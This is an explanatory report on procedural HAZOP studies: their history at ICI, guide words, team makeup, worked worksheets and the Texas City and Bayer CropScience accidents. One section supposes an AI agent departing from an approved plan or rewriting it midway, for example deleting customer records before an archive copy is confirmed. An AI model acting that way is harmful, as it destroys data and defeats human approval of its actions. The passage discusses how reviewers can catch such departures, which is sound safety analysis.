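# Procedural HAZOP and human-error taxonomies for reviewing sequences of actions

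## What is a hazard study of a procedure?

A hazard study of a procedure is a structured review of written instructions. A small team takes the steps one at a time and asks what would happen if someone skipped the step, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong moment, and whether anything would then prevent harm. Teams in the chemical industry usually do this with an adapted form of the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. This procedural HAZOP goes through the steps of a procedure instead of the parts of a plant, so a typical entry in its records is "operator opens this valve too early" rather than "more pressure in this vessel".

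Hazard studies of procedures mainly cover non-routine operations, such as startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Operators have less practice at these jobs, more depends on their decisions, and some automatic protections may be off. Batch processes, which make a product in a fixed series of steps instead of a steady stream, need the same kind of study even during normal operation.

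### Origin at ICI

HAZOP comes from the British chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In the early 1960s ICI managers were already using a technique called critical examination to question their own decisions, and Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. Trevor Kletz, an ICI safety adviser, is sometimes credited with inventing HAZOP, but Flavell-While's 2012 profile, *Trevor Kletz*, reports that he disclaimed the credit. He called Gee's exercise the first recognisable HAZOP and said he had been too busy running the existing plants to take much interest. According to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations and their consequences. The year is uncertain. Rausand's lecture slides, *HAZOP* (2005), give 1963, Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today,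 Tomorrow* (2018) gives 1964, and the French engineering encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur gives 1965.

The method took several years to develop. Plants were growing fast and did not always work. Crawley mentions one that needed about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. He dates the first trial of the fully developed method to 1968, on a boiler plant. H. G. Lawley of ICI published a paper on operability studies in 1974. In June of that year, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Soon afterwards, the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first HAZOP course outside ICI, and every place was filled. An industry guide followed in 1977.

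Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA)*, state that the procedural form of hazard study is older than the equipment form. They say ICI started with two questions about each step (what happens if someone skips it, and what happens if someone does it wrong) and later split these into a longer list of prompts. Bridges and Clark are consultants who specialise in such reviews, and they cite no source for this history.

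The other accounts suggest the opposite. Gee's team examined the design of an unbuilt plant. Crawley, who co-wrote the Institution's HAZOP guides, says the original intent was to examine the steady state of a large continuous process, because the ICI division in question specialised in such processes. Rausand also writes that the technique started with chemical process systems and later spread to complex operations. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of HAZOPS in Getting It Right First Time*, describes the study of piping and instrument drawings as the classical approach and distinguishes it from a "Task Hazop" of operating sequences, which uses extra prompts such as "early", "late" and "repeat". These accounts are not fully independent, since Flavell-While and Crawley both draw on Kletz's autobiography, but the claim is still probably wrong as stated.

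Critical examination comes from method study, a branch of industrial engineering that breaks a job into parts and asks what, how, when, where and why about each one. People were asking these questions about the steps of a job before anyone applied them to a phenol plant. Lihou also traces the true origin of HAZOP to method study, as Elliott and Owen of ICI presented it in a 1968 paper on critical examination. When the 2015 edition of the Institution's guide included a worked study of a written procedure, Crawley remarked that HAZOP had in some respects returned to its roots in method study. The international HAZOP standard gained a case study of a procedure only in its 2016 edition, according to Primatech (2017), a process-safety consultancy. So the prompts that teams now apply to human actions are mostly ones that engineers first wrote for flows, pressures and temperatures and then reinterpreted.

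### From intention to recommendation

A HAZOP team first agrees on the intention, because a deviation is a departure from it. The intention is how the process should behave at a piece of equipment, or what a step in a procedure should achieve. The team then applies a guide word, a short prompt such as "no", "more" or "reverse". In an equipment study, the team combines the guide word with a physical quantity called a parameter, so "no" and "flow" give "no flow". Rausand writes this rule as "guide word + parameter = deviation". In a procedure study, the team applies the guide word directly to the intention of the step, so "skip" applied to "close the drain valve" gives an open drain valve.

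A deviation is a departure from the intention, and people easily confuse it with its cause. If cooling water stops circulating because a pump has failed, the loss of circulation is the deviation and the failed pump is the cause, as Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* points out. The distinction matters more for procedures than for equipment, because "operator error" looks like a cause but doesn't explain why the deviation happened. Bridges and Clark want the team to look for underlying causes, such as a poorly labeled valve or an operator who has two jobs to do at once.

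The team works forward from the deviation to its consequences, then lists the safeguards, which are anything that prevents the deviation, reveals it or limits its harm. Rausand includes alarms, automatic controls that compensate for the deviation, trips that stop the activity, relief valves that release pressure, and human operators who notice the deviation. If the safeguards look inadequate for the consequence, the team makes a recommendation and assigns someone to follow it up.

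### One plant section, two studies

Bridges and Clark describe a company that studied the same equipment in both ways. The equipment fed catalyst to a reactor. It normally ran continuously, but operators frequently isolated it, let the pressure out, refilled it and restarted it while a standby feeder supplied the reactor.

An equipment study of such a feeder takes continuous running as its baseline. The team would work through the parameters along the feed line and, at "reverse flow", ask what could drive fluid from the reactor back up the line and whether the relief valve on the vessel at the other end could handle it. In this case the equipment study produced a recommendation about that relief valve, but it could not easily show how an ordinary refill might cause the backflow.

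The team then went through the written steps for switching between feeders. It found no step for closing the valve on the drain line and no later step for verifying that the valve was closed. The operators on the team recalled that classroom training had not mentioned the valve and that field training had covered it only sometimes. The finding can be written as the following chain.

| Link | Meaning | Restarting the catalyst feeder |
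|---|---|---|
| Intention | What the step should achieve | Open the feed line so that catalyst flows to the reactor |
| Guide word | A short prompt that suggests a deviation | "Missing" (an earlier step that the procedure lacks) |
| Deviation | A departure from the intention | The drain valve is still open when the operator opens the feed line, and the flow reverses |
| Cause | Why the deviation could happen | No written step for closing the valve, and patchy training |
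| Consequence | What the deviation leads to | Fluid rushes back from the reactor into a knock-out drum (a vessel that separates liquid from gas) and can overpressurise it |
| Safeguard | Anything that prevents the deviation, reveals it or limits its harm | An operator who recognises the sound of backflow; the relief valve on the drum |
| Recommendation | A change that the team proposes | Correct the sequence, explain in the text what an open drain valve can do, add a checklist, and make sure that the relief valve can handle reverse flow |

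The senior operators realized that the first of those safeguards was weak. They would have known at once that the rushing sound was abnormal, but a new colleague might not, and might react too slowly. The team revised its view of how likely the error was, and the company eventually fitted a larger relief valve. Bridges and Clark report that about 3% of the site's more than 3,000 relief valves, or roughly 90, needed resizing because of scenarios that only the analysis of non-routine operation had found. The paper doesn't name the company, and nobody outside can check the figure, but the decision to replace relief valves suggests that the company took the hazards seriously.

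### What a hazard study is not

Plants also review procedures for other reasons, so a manager who hears that a procedure has been reviewed may assume the wrong kind of review.

One of these is the check that the procedure is accurate. According to *Operating procedures*, from the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the text should match what operators really do, including any unofficial step that has become part of the job. The writer should base important procedures on a formal task analysis, and somebody should walk through the procedure in the plant before it is issued. A hazard study examines what happens when people do not follow the instructions, which this check does not cover. By their own estimate, Bridges and Clark put an operator's chance of making a mistake in following a procedure in the process industries at more than 1 in 100, rising to as much as 1 in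 10 per task when fatigue, lack of practice and the rush to restart combine. Even at a tenth of those rates, errors would occur in a plant that runs many procedures many times.

The two reviews can find some of the same problems. The missing drain-valve step was a defect in the text, and a good accuracy check might have caught it. Crawley says one unexpected conclusion of the worked study in the 2015 guide was that the original procedure was dangerous, meaning that it endangered anyone who followed it. The accuracy check should come first. Bridges and Clark advise a company whose procedures are less than about 80% accurate to correct them before attempting a full study of the steps, since a team learns little by studying deviations from a text that nobody follows.

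The other review is the job safety analysis, which lists a worker's tasks and the protection needed against slips, falls, cuts, burns and fumes. In an informal survey of more than 100 companies, Bridges and Clark found that many did some form of this analysis but most did no hazard study of their procedures. To show what a job safety analysis can miss, they describe a reactor with a feed valve and a steam valve. Opening the steam valve first gives the operator no greater risk of a burn than opening it second, so a job safety analysis would not flag either order. But if the steam valve is opened first, steam without feed may overheat the reactor and set off an exothermic decomposition, a chemical breakdown that gives out heat.

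Procedure reviewers sort such errors into two families. An omission is a failure to do all or part of a required action, such as never opening the feed valve. A commission is an action done wrongly, such as opening the steam valve too early, or one done when it should not happen at all. The families describe what an observer would see, not whether the operator forgot, misread a label or misunderstood the process. One event can belong to both. Bridges and Clark report that a team studying a rebuilt polyethylene plant in Texas considered an operator who goes to the wrong panel and resets the wrong switch. This is a commission at one switch and an omission at the other, and a team that records only the commission may never ask what the untouched switch was meant to protect.

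### From plant procedures to agent plans

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A tool call is one such action on an outside system, such as querying a database or deleting a file. An agent plan is the written list of steps that an agent proposes or is given before it acts. Some agents show the plan to a person and wait for approval before making any tool call that changes something.

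Suppose that an agent needs to free space on a company's server. It proposes to copy old customer records to an archive, confirm that the copy is complete, and delete the originals. A person reviewing this plan is in much the same position as a HAZOP team with a startup procedure. The steps are in order, the reviewer can state the intention of each, and nothing has happened yet. As with the steam valve, every action is permitted, and the danger lies in a departure from the plan, such as a deletion that starts before the copy has finished or a confirmation that establishes only that the archive exists. An approver who asks whether the plan looks right is doing something close to the accuracy check. A hazard study requires the approver to ask what happens if step two fails and step three goes ahead, and a plan can look right even if nobody has asked this.

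Bridges and Clark mention that teams can analyse any procedure with these techniques, "even a computer program", and Rausand lists software among the subjects of HAZOP, but neither gives an example. A conventional program is also an imperfect comparison, since it repeats the same instructions on every run, whereas an agent may depart from its plan or rewrite it halfway through. Plant procedures may stay in use for years, and the team that studies one includes people who have used it. The agent that writes a plan often executes it too, possibly only once, and the approver may be one person with only a minute to review it.

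How well can a method engineers built for people following written procedures find the dangerous steps in an agent's plan before the agent acts? Which of its guide words apply unchanged, and what has to change for the others?

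## How is a procedural HAZOP carried out?

A team first decides whether the written procedure is good enough to study. It then defines the starting state of the plant, splits each written step into single actions and agrees on the intention of each action. It applies the guide words only after this preparation, and follows each credible deviation through to a recommendation.

The most detailed instructions for a procedural HAZOP come from Bridges and Clark, whose firm, the Process Improvement Institute, sells these studies and trains people to lead them. Readers can judge their advice on technique on its merits, but most of their figures are estimates from their own practice. Two sources without that commercial interest are Rausand, who taught at a Norwegian university, and IEC 61882, the HAZOP standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Hazard and operability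 studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) is a word-for-word British reprint of the standard's first edition.

### Is the procedure ready?

Bridges and Clark's threshold of about 80% accuracy is meant to keep a team from studying a written procedure that operators don't follow. If the procedure lists closing valve A before valve B, but operators always close B first, the team will spend its time on a "deviation" that happens every day and may never ask what could go wrong with the order operators use.

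Below the threshold, they suggest studying the equipment in continuous operation and adding a general prompt such as "deviations during on-line maintenance". They estimate that this finds about 10% of the scenarios that can occur in non-routine operation. Meanwhile, the company writes accurate procedures as fast as it can, and the team then returns to study the steps.

BSI independently supports the principle, telling the study leader to correct a flawed or incomplete description before the study begins and warning that a HAZOP covers only what appears in the description. The 80% figure has weaker support. Bridges and Clark cite their own firm's training course for it, and they don't say whether it refers to steps, details within steps or whole procedures. They also set a higher threshold of 95% for a procedure meant to reduce human error, because they think operators can compensate for the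 remaining 5%. So 80% is roughly the point at which a study becomes worth the team's time, and a procedure that only just reaches it still needs work.

### Starting state, actions and intentions

The team first lists the assumed conditions at the start of step 1, such as an empty vessel or a running standby pump. Rausand calls these boundary conditions and has the team apply guide words to them too. The team can then ask what happens if the vessel is only partly empty, a deviation that exists before anyone performs a step.

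Next the team splits the numbered steps into single actions. One step may contain three or five, and Bridges and Clark find them by looking for the verbs. If a step tells the operator to stop a pump, close a valve and open a vent, applying "skip" to the whole step suggests that the operator does none of these. The more dangerous case may be that the operator opens the vent with the pump still running, and the team is more likely to think of it when each action has its own line.

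The team then agrees on what each action should achieve, which takes more thought than copying the instruction. For example, the purpose of "Close the drain valve" may be to stop fluid flowing back from a reactor. If the operator turns the valve but it still leaks, the action has not achieved that purpose.

### Who sits on the team?

BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The leader should not be closely associated with the design. A recorder takes the minutes. Every study also needs a designer, who explains how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user, who explains the conditions in which people will operate it. Specialists may attend for part of the time.

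Users may have only a small role in an equipment study. Rausand's basic team for a process plant is a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer, and an operating team leader joins only if the process calls for it. Bridges and Clark consider this inadequate for procedures and say that a thorough review usually requires two operators, one senior and one junior.

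Operators know which steps people reorder, which valve has no label and what everyone does without being told, none of which is on the drawings. The junior operator is there because experienced operators miss some problems. In the study of the catalyst feeder, the senior operators had to imagine how a newcomer would react to the sound of backflow, which a junior operator could have told them directly.

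The person who wrote the procedure can help explain it but is a poor choice of leader. Rausand lists "This is my design/procedure" as a common pitfall, since a member defending their own work isn't looking for ways it could fail.

### The guide words

Bridges and Clark use seven guide words and an optional eighth, "missing". The definitions below paraphrase theirs. The illustrative examples all concern one instruction: "Run the stirrer while adding 50 kg of catalyst to tank A."

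| Guide word | Meaning when applied to a step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The procedure lacks a step or precaution that should come before this one | No earlier step tells the operator to empty the tank |
| Skip | The operator does not do what the step is meant to do | The operator adds no catalyst |
| Part of | The operator does only a portion of it; this usually applies to steps with two or more nearly simultaneous actions | The operator adds the catalyst with the stirrer off |
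| More | The operator does too much, or works too fast | 80 kg goes in, or 50 kg goes in all at once |
| Less | The operator does too little, or works too slowly | Only 20 kg goes in |
| Out of sequence | The operator performs the step too early in the sequence | The catalyst goes in before the solvent |
| As well as | The operator does the step correctly, and something else happens or the operator does something else too | The operator also opens the steam valve to save time |
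| Other than, or reverse | The operator uses the wrong device or material, or operates the right device in the wrong way | The catalyst goes into tank B |

The guide words "skip", "part of" and "missing" describe omissions, and the others describe commissions. "Other than" always implies a "skip" as well. The team passes over words that don't suit a step, such as "more" and "less" for a valve that is either open or closed.

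The shorter form has only two guide phrases. "Step not performed" covers a step that the operator leaves out, in whole or in part, including one missing from the procedure. "Step performed wrong" covers a step that the operator meant to do but did in the wrong amount, on the wrong component or in the wrong order. In a 1988 inspection directive, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration asks for the consequences of the same two failures.

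The what-if form has no guide words. The team reads the whole procedure, asks which mistakes could lead to the consequences it is worried about, and records causes and safeguards as usual. This is much faster, but it starts from harms the team already has in mind, and nothing requires the team to examine steps that look dull.

Bridges and Clark choose among the three forms by hazard. They use the full set for steps where a deviation could have extremely large consequences. They use the two phrases for complex systems, costly mistakes or steps with several possible consequences, and also when the leader knows the full set well enough to supply the missing prompts from memory. They use what-if for simple, low-hazard tasks. Before the meeting, the leader goes through the procedures with an operator and marks which form each section needs, so one procedure may get more than one. In practice,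 most procedures get the what-if form and few get the full set. They say newly trained leaders tend to overdo the analysis.

The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to judge how hazardous a procedure is before the study that is supposed to identify its hazards. If a hazardous procedure looks harmless, it gets the form of study least likely to reveal the hazard. Asking an operator as well as an engineer makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

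### Order and clock time

Bridges and Clark define "out of sequence" as a step performed too early. With this definition, the team can find any swap in the order. For example, if the operator does step 4 after step 5, the team will find that step 5 came too early. But the definition doesn't cover a step done in the right order but an hour late. "Less" includes working too slowly, which is different from starting late.

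BSI uses "before" and "after" for order, such as mixing or heating that happens too soon or too late in a sequence, and "early" and "late" for clock time, such as cooling that starts at the wrong time. These four supplement the seven basic guide words ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"), and a team may add others if it agrees on them before the examination begins. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), still has a table of guide words for time and order, now headed as examples. It also has an improved case study of a procedure, about sounding horns in a yard where trains are parked. The first edition had a shorter worked example of a procedure.

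The conference abstract *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013) also lists delay, along with sequencing and missing steps, among the things a step-by-step review should consider. It says the field lacked a strongly documented method. But in 2011 Bridges and Clark had pointed to a section on procedures added to an industry guideline in 2008, so either that section had not reached many practitioners or they did not find it sufficient.

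Time is often part of the recipe in batch processes, and Rausand notes that teams use "too early" and "too late" mainly for such processes. In the usual batch study, according to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, the team takes each step in turn and applies the guide words to the system during that step. The team would therefore ask about "more pressure" in the vessel during step 4, whereas a procedural HAZOP team would ask about doing too much of step 4. The Ministry calls the technique very repetitive but necessary for a complete study. Bridges and Clark recommend studying only the deviations of the steps in a batch plant, since it has no long steady state to examine.

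Rausand says that a procedural HAZOP should look at technical failures as well as human errors. A team can do this by listing a stuck valve, for example, as one reason why a step did not achieve its intention. Guide words for overlapping tasks, such as interference from other people working nearby, raise separate timing problems.

### From deviation to recommendation

Once the team has a credible deviation, it looks for causes beyond "operator error". In one study that Bridges and Clark describe, the causes included a label that was not distinct enough and an operator's belief that a colleague had already done the step. For the guide word "missing", a typical cause is that neither the text nor the training tells the operator to open the discharge valve before starting the pump. Bridges and Clark report an expert estimate that only about 10% of workplace accidents due to human error come from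 personal influences such as health, emotional state or carelessness. They cite no source for the estimate, but looking beyond carelessness is useful regardless, because a team that finds a bad label can recommend a better one instead of only recommending more care.

The team then works out the consequences and lists the safeguards. BSI asks the team to record every hazard, even if an alarm or other protection already exists. Otherwise the team may move on once someone mentions an alarm, without checking whether it works during a startup.

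Before a HAZOP, the project manager and the study leader agree whether the team should suggest remedies or only identify problems. Either way, the record names a person to follow up each item. Proposing solutions is not the main purpose of the study, and Rausand warns against spending too much of the meeting on them. When teams do propose changes, the best one may be to the equipment rather than the text of the procedure. Bridges and Clark describe recommendations for interlocks (devices that block an action until a condition is met) and for parts redesigned so that they cannot be operated wrongly.

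### A worked step

Bridges and Clark's published example comes from an alkylation unit, a part of a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid (HF) as a catalyst to turn olefins (reactive hydrocarbons) into a component of petrol. The procedure is for a cooling water failure. In step 2, operators "block in" (shut off) the olefin feed to each of the two reactors at the flow control valves. The team used the two guide phrases and found five groups of causes.

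| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Main safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not performed | Operators miss one reactor because the control room and the field misunderstand each other, or a control valve sticks open or leaks | Olefin keeps flowing into a reactor without cooling; a runaway reaction or overfilling raises the pressure | Temperature, pressure and level alarms; flow indication; the sound of flow across the valve | None |
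| Not performed | An operator does not check that the bypass valve is closed, because the procedure does not mention it, or the bypass leaks | As above | The same alarms; training to check bypasses; a flow indicator that is probably too insensitive for a small flow | None |
| Not performed | An operator does not command the control valve closed, because the text has "block in" instead of "close" | The valve may open fully at restart and send too much olefin to the reactor | Training of control room staff | Adopt rules for writing procedures, including common terms |
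| Performed wrong | An operator closes the valves before stopping the pump that feeds them, mainly because the steps are in the wrong order | The pump pushes against a closed valve; its seal may fail, with a leak and a small fire | Step 3, which stops the pump; operators usually do step 3 first anyway | Move step 3 ahead of step 2 |
| Performed wrong | A field operator closes the block valves on both sides of the control valve | Trapped liquid expands as it warms and may damage a valve | Training to close only one | None |

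The fourth row is the reversed pair of steps. An operator who followed the text exactly would close the valves and leave the pump running against them, damaging the pump. The plant avoided this mainly because its operators did not follow the text, which is a poor safeguard because it works only while experienced people are on shift. The row also shows why the team has to agree on what a step should achieve. A team that assumed the written order was correct would have looked for departures from it and might have missed that the order itself was the problem.

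Three of the five rows stem from faults in the written procedure: the missing precaution about the bypass, the ambiguous term and the wrong order. Using the guide phrases, the team found these faults only indirectly, when it asked about causes. Rausand gives an alternative set, adapted from the human-reliability specialist Barry Kirwan, that covers such faults directly with phrases including "unclear", "step in wrong place" and "incorrect information". A team that suspects its procedures are badly written could reasonably use this set alongside the usual one.

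The worksheet also has gaps. It makes no recommendation about the bypass valve, although the flow indicator would probably not reveal a small leak and adding a line to the procedure would be easy. It has no entry for shutting off the feed late, even though cooling has already been lost and olefin keeps entering the reactor until the feed is shut off. Applying the guide word "Late" from the international standard would have identified this deviation immediately. By Bridges and Clark's own rule, an emergency procedure in which a deviation can lead to a runaway reaction seems to need the full set of guide words, though their exception for an experienced leader may explain why the full set wasn't used.

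Moving a step changes the conditions under which the next step begins, so the new sequence needs its own review. BSI advises the project manager to consider reconvening the team before any significant change takes effect.

### Steps that only check

Bridges and Clark tell teams not to analyse steps that begin with "ensure", "check", "verify" or "inspect". Suppose step 6 is "close the drain valve" and step 7 is "verify that the drain valve is closed". Skipping step 7 matters only if something went wrong at step 6, and the team has already studied that case, with step 7 listed as a safeguard. A separate entry for step 7 would give "loss of one safeguard" as its consequence and add nothing. Similarly, in an equipment study, the team lists a relief valve as a safeguard against overpressure and does not study it as a part of the process.

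The rule saves time, and it works as long as each check appears as a safeguard elsewhere. But if a procedure opens with "verify that the reactor is empty", and the reactor is emptied in another procedure, no earlier step has this check as its safeguard. A team that follows the rule mechanically would drop the check and never ask what happens when the reactor is half full. Rausand's practice of applying guide words to the boundary conditions prevents this omission, because the team then examines the assumption that the reactor is empty.

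A check listed as a safeguard can also be weak. If the same operator closes a valve and verifies it a few seconds later, whatever led them to the wrong valve the first time will probably lead them there again. The team therefore has to judge how good a check is when listing it, because under the rule there is no later point to do so.

### What does a study cost?

The best public figure for how long a procedural HAZOP takes comes from the Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, where an accident in 1989 destroyed the polyethylene units. For the first rebuilt unit, a team applied the seven guide words to each of the roughly 700 steps in the startup, shutdown and online maintenance procedures that changed the state of the system. Bridges and Clark report that this took 2.5 weeks of meetings at 40 hours a week, or about 8.6 minutes per step. The preceding study of about 200 sections of equipment took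 3.5 weeks, or about 42 minutes per section if those weeks were also 40 hours long.

Meeting time understates the total work because the whole team attends. With the four to seven people that BSI recommends, 8.6 minutes per step takes between half an hour and an hour of staff time, not counting time spent preparing documents and following up recommendations.

At 8.6 minutes a step, a team using seven guide words has a little over a minute for each. Safety Solutions, another company in this business, puts the pace of an ordinary equipment HAZOP at perhaps 50 to 75 rows a day in *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, where a row is one guide word applied to one section. The team in the Phillips study got through 4,900 combinations of step and guide word in about twelve and a half eight-hour days, or nearly 400 a day. It must have dismissed most of them in seconds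 and spent its time on the rest. Safety Solutions recommends this approach because teams become tired and bored when they work through combinations that add no insight.

Quick dismissal is reasonable for "more" applied to an on-off switch, but it is riskier late in the day in the second week, when the team may be tired. Rausand would limit each session to two hours, so a 40-hour week means four sessions a day for five days. The written record may not show where attention lapsed. BSI distinguishes full recording, in which the team writes down the result of every combination, from recording by exception, in which it writes down only the problems. Recording by exception is easier to manage, but afterwards nobody can tell whether the team considered and rejected an unrecorded combination or never considered it.

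Bridges and Clark offer one piece of evidence that the pace was adequate. The plant later had to do a separate, quantitative analysis of clearing a plugged pipe on the reactor, the task that had gone wrong in 1989, and this produced no new recommendations. However, it covered only that task, which the team had every reason to study closely. Bridges and Clark also estimate that using the two guide phrases would have cut the study to less than two weeks with little or no loss of thoroughness, but nobody ran the shorter study to check whether it would be as thorough.

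## What did hazard reviews miss before accidents in startup, shutdown and maintenance?

The extra weeks of meetings are justified only if a study of the steps finds hazards that a study of the equipment misses. Advocates of procedural studies often cite two accidents in which operators were restarting a unit that had already been through a hazard study, and departed from the written startup procedure in ways that had become habitual.

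### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 170-foot tower while restarting it after maintenance. The tower separated a hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into a light part and a heavy part, and was in the isomerization unit, which made components for petrol. The overfilling led to explosions and fires that killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

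The written procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level instrument read 50%, or about 6.5 feet. They then had to set the outlet valve to automatic, so that heavy raffinate flowed to storage, and heat the tower slowly. The instrument covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. If the liquid rose above that span, operators could not readily tell how much the tower held.

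The night crew began filling at 2:15 a.m. An alarm sounded at a reading of 72%, but the alarm on a separate high-level switch, set about four inches higher, failed to sound. The lead operator stopped at a reading of 99%, when the actual level was about 13 feet, and left the outlet valve closed for the next shift. The procedure assumed one continuous startup and had no instructions for pausing. The lead operator left no record of the steps he had completed, so the day operator had little information beyond a one-line entry in the logbook.

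The day operator resumed the feed at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. He believed he had instructions not to send heavy raffinate to storage, and experience had taught him to keep the level high to protect the furnace. For about three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out, while the level reading slowly fell.

| Time | What happened | Level on the instrument | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
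| Before 5:00 a.m. | The night crew stops filling | 8.95 ft | 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | Operators light two more burners | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | Operators increase the fuel to the furnace | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | Operators cut the fuel and start to open the outlet valve | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | More liquid is leaving the tower than entering it | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Opening the outlet valve was the right action, but by then it helped cause the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the bottom of the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The amount of liquid in the tower had begun to fall, but the liquid expanded as it heated and began to boil, and at 1:14 p.m. it spilled over the top. Three relief valves opened and released nearly 52,000 gallons into a disposal system that ended in a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, and the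 resulting vapour cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m. Everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the base of the stack.

In *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, Bridges and Marshall (2016) say that the refinery had earlier done an equipment HAZOP centred on continuous running, and that the team had judged the high-level switch not to be critical. The team reasoned that instruments on neighbouring units would reveal a level problem, and that an operator would see the level in a sight glass, a window on the liquid, during rounds twice a shift. Bridges and Marshall cite no source for this account. Bridges is the consultant who wrote the 2011 paper with Clark, and Marshall worked for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), although their 2016 paper is not OSHA policy.

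Neither argument holds during a startup. Operators expect neighbouring units to fluctuate then, so a swing there would not alarm them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that residue had made the sight glass unreadable for several years. If the account is right, the team never had to ask what would happen if operators fed the tower and nobody opened the outlet valve. The tower would fill, and no instrument would measure the level above nine feet.

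### Would a study of the steps have caught it?

Bridges and Marshall write that a team studying the startup would probably have recognised the switch as a critical safety device. The team might also have recommended moving the switch higher up the tower and connecting it to an interlock that shuts off the feed. Bridges and Marshall wrote this eleven years after the accident, knowing which switch had failed.

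The guide words lead to the right deviation. Applying "skip" to opening the outlet valve gives a tower that fills and never empties, and applying "more" to filling to 50% gives an overfull tower. A team could identify these deviations from the text alone.

The text would then have misled the team when they judged how likely the deviation was and what would stop it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of the unit's 19 startups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them the level rose beyond the range of the instrument, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total. Operators overfilled the tower on purpose, because the level swung sharply in nearly every startup and a tower that ran empty could damage the furnace. Their actions suggest that they did not know too much liquid was also dangerous.

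A team that knew only the written procedure would have recorded overfilling as a mistake and the alarm as the safeguard against it, even though operators were used to running with the alarm on. It might have recommended an interlock at the switch's existing height of 7.9 feet. At least 15 of the 19 startups went above that height, so the interlock would have interrupted most of them and given operators a strong reason to bypass it. Only a team that knew what operators really did would find it obvious to recommend moving the switch higher.

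The operators on the team could have explained this, but they might also have said that a full tower was normal. The day operator believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range. The computer records of past startups would have shown these deviations, but engineers and supervisors told investigators that they were unaware of them. A useful study would therefore have needed those records as well as the procedure and the operators.

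Bridges and Marshall want a procedure to be at least 90% accurate before a team studies it, which is stricter than the 80% in the 2011 paper. By that rule, the team should not have started with this startup procedure until it was corrected. Correcting it would have forced somebody to ask why operators overfilled the tower, and that question might have been more useful than any guide word. The overnight pause is harder to catch because guide words apply to written steps, and no written step had one crew stop and another carry on hours later. A team would probably have found this hazard only by questioning the assumed starting state, for instance by asking what happens if the tower already contains liquid.

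Finding the hazard would also not have been enough to prevent the accident. Operators had reported that the level instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the startup. A supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated eight earlier serious releases from the same stack. A procedural study that included operators and past records would probably have identified the overfilling hazard, but there is much less reason to think this refinery would have acted on it.

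### Bayer CropScience, 2008

The hazard study for the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, had considered the explosion that later happened there. The plant made methomyl, an insecticide. Waste solvent containing up to about 22% methomyl went to a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater, where heat broke down the methomyl so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. This breakdown releases heat. If the vessel is already at about 135 °C, methomyl breaks down as it arrives and the cooling system can remove the heat. If the vessel is cold, methomyl accumulates and can all break down at once when the vessel warms up.

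This is why the order of the steps mattered. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the written procedure required operators to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, start the circulation pump and heat the solvent. Before adding the waste, they also had to send a sample to the laboratory to confirm that it contained no more than 0.5% methomyl. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough and the liquid was circulating.

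On 28 August 2008 the plant was restarting after a long outage, with a new control system and a new residue treater. The crew skipped the solvent fill and the heating. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began running waste into the nearly empty treater. Nobody discussed the treater at the 6 a.m. shift change, and the day shift's outside operator, who would have taken the samples, didn't know it was in use.

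Meanwhile, a fault upstream had raised the methomyl in the waste to as much as 40%. The methomyl had stayed dissolved, so when staff opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl yet. Nobody read the laboratory results that would have revealed the mistake. An operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., and the temperature began to climb steadily less than half an hour later. At 10:33 p.m., more than 18 hours after the feed valve opened, the vessel exploded. The explosion killed two employees who had gone to look for a blocked vent, one at the scene and the other 41 days later.

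Bayer had analyzed the hazards of this process twice before. In 1994 a team considered a high concentration of methomyl and judged the interlocks adequate protection, but did not look at operator errors or at startup and shutdown. In 2005 a team did an equipment HAZOP and considered a runaway reaction that bursts the residue treater. It concluded that the temperature interlock and the written sequence were enough, assuming without checking that operators followed the procedure and that the interlocks were active in every mode of operation.

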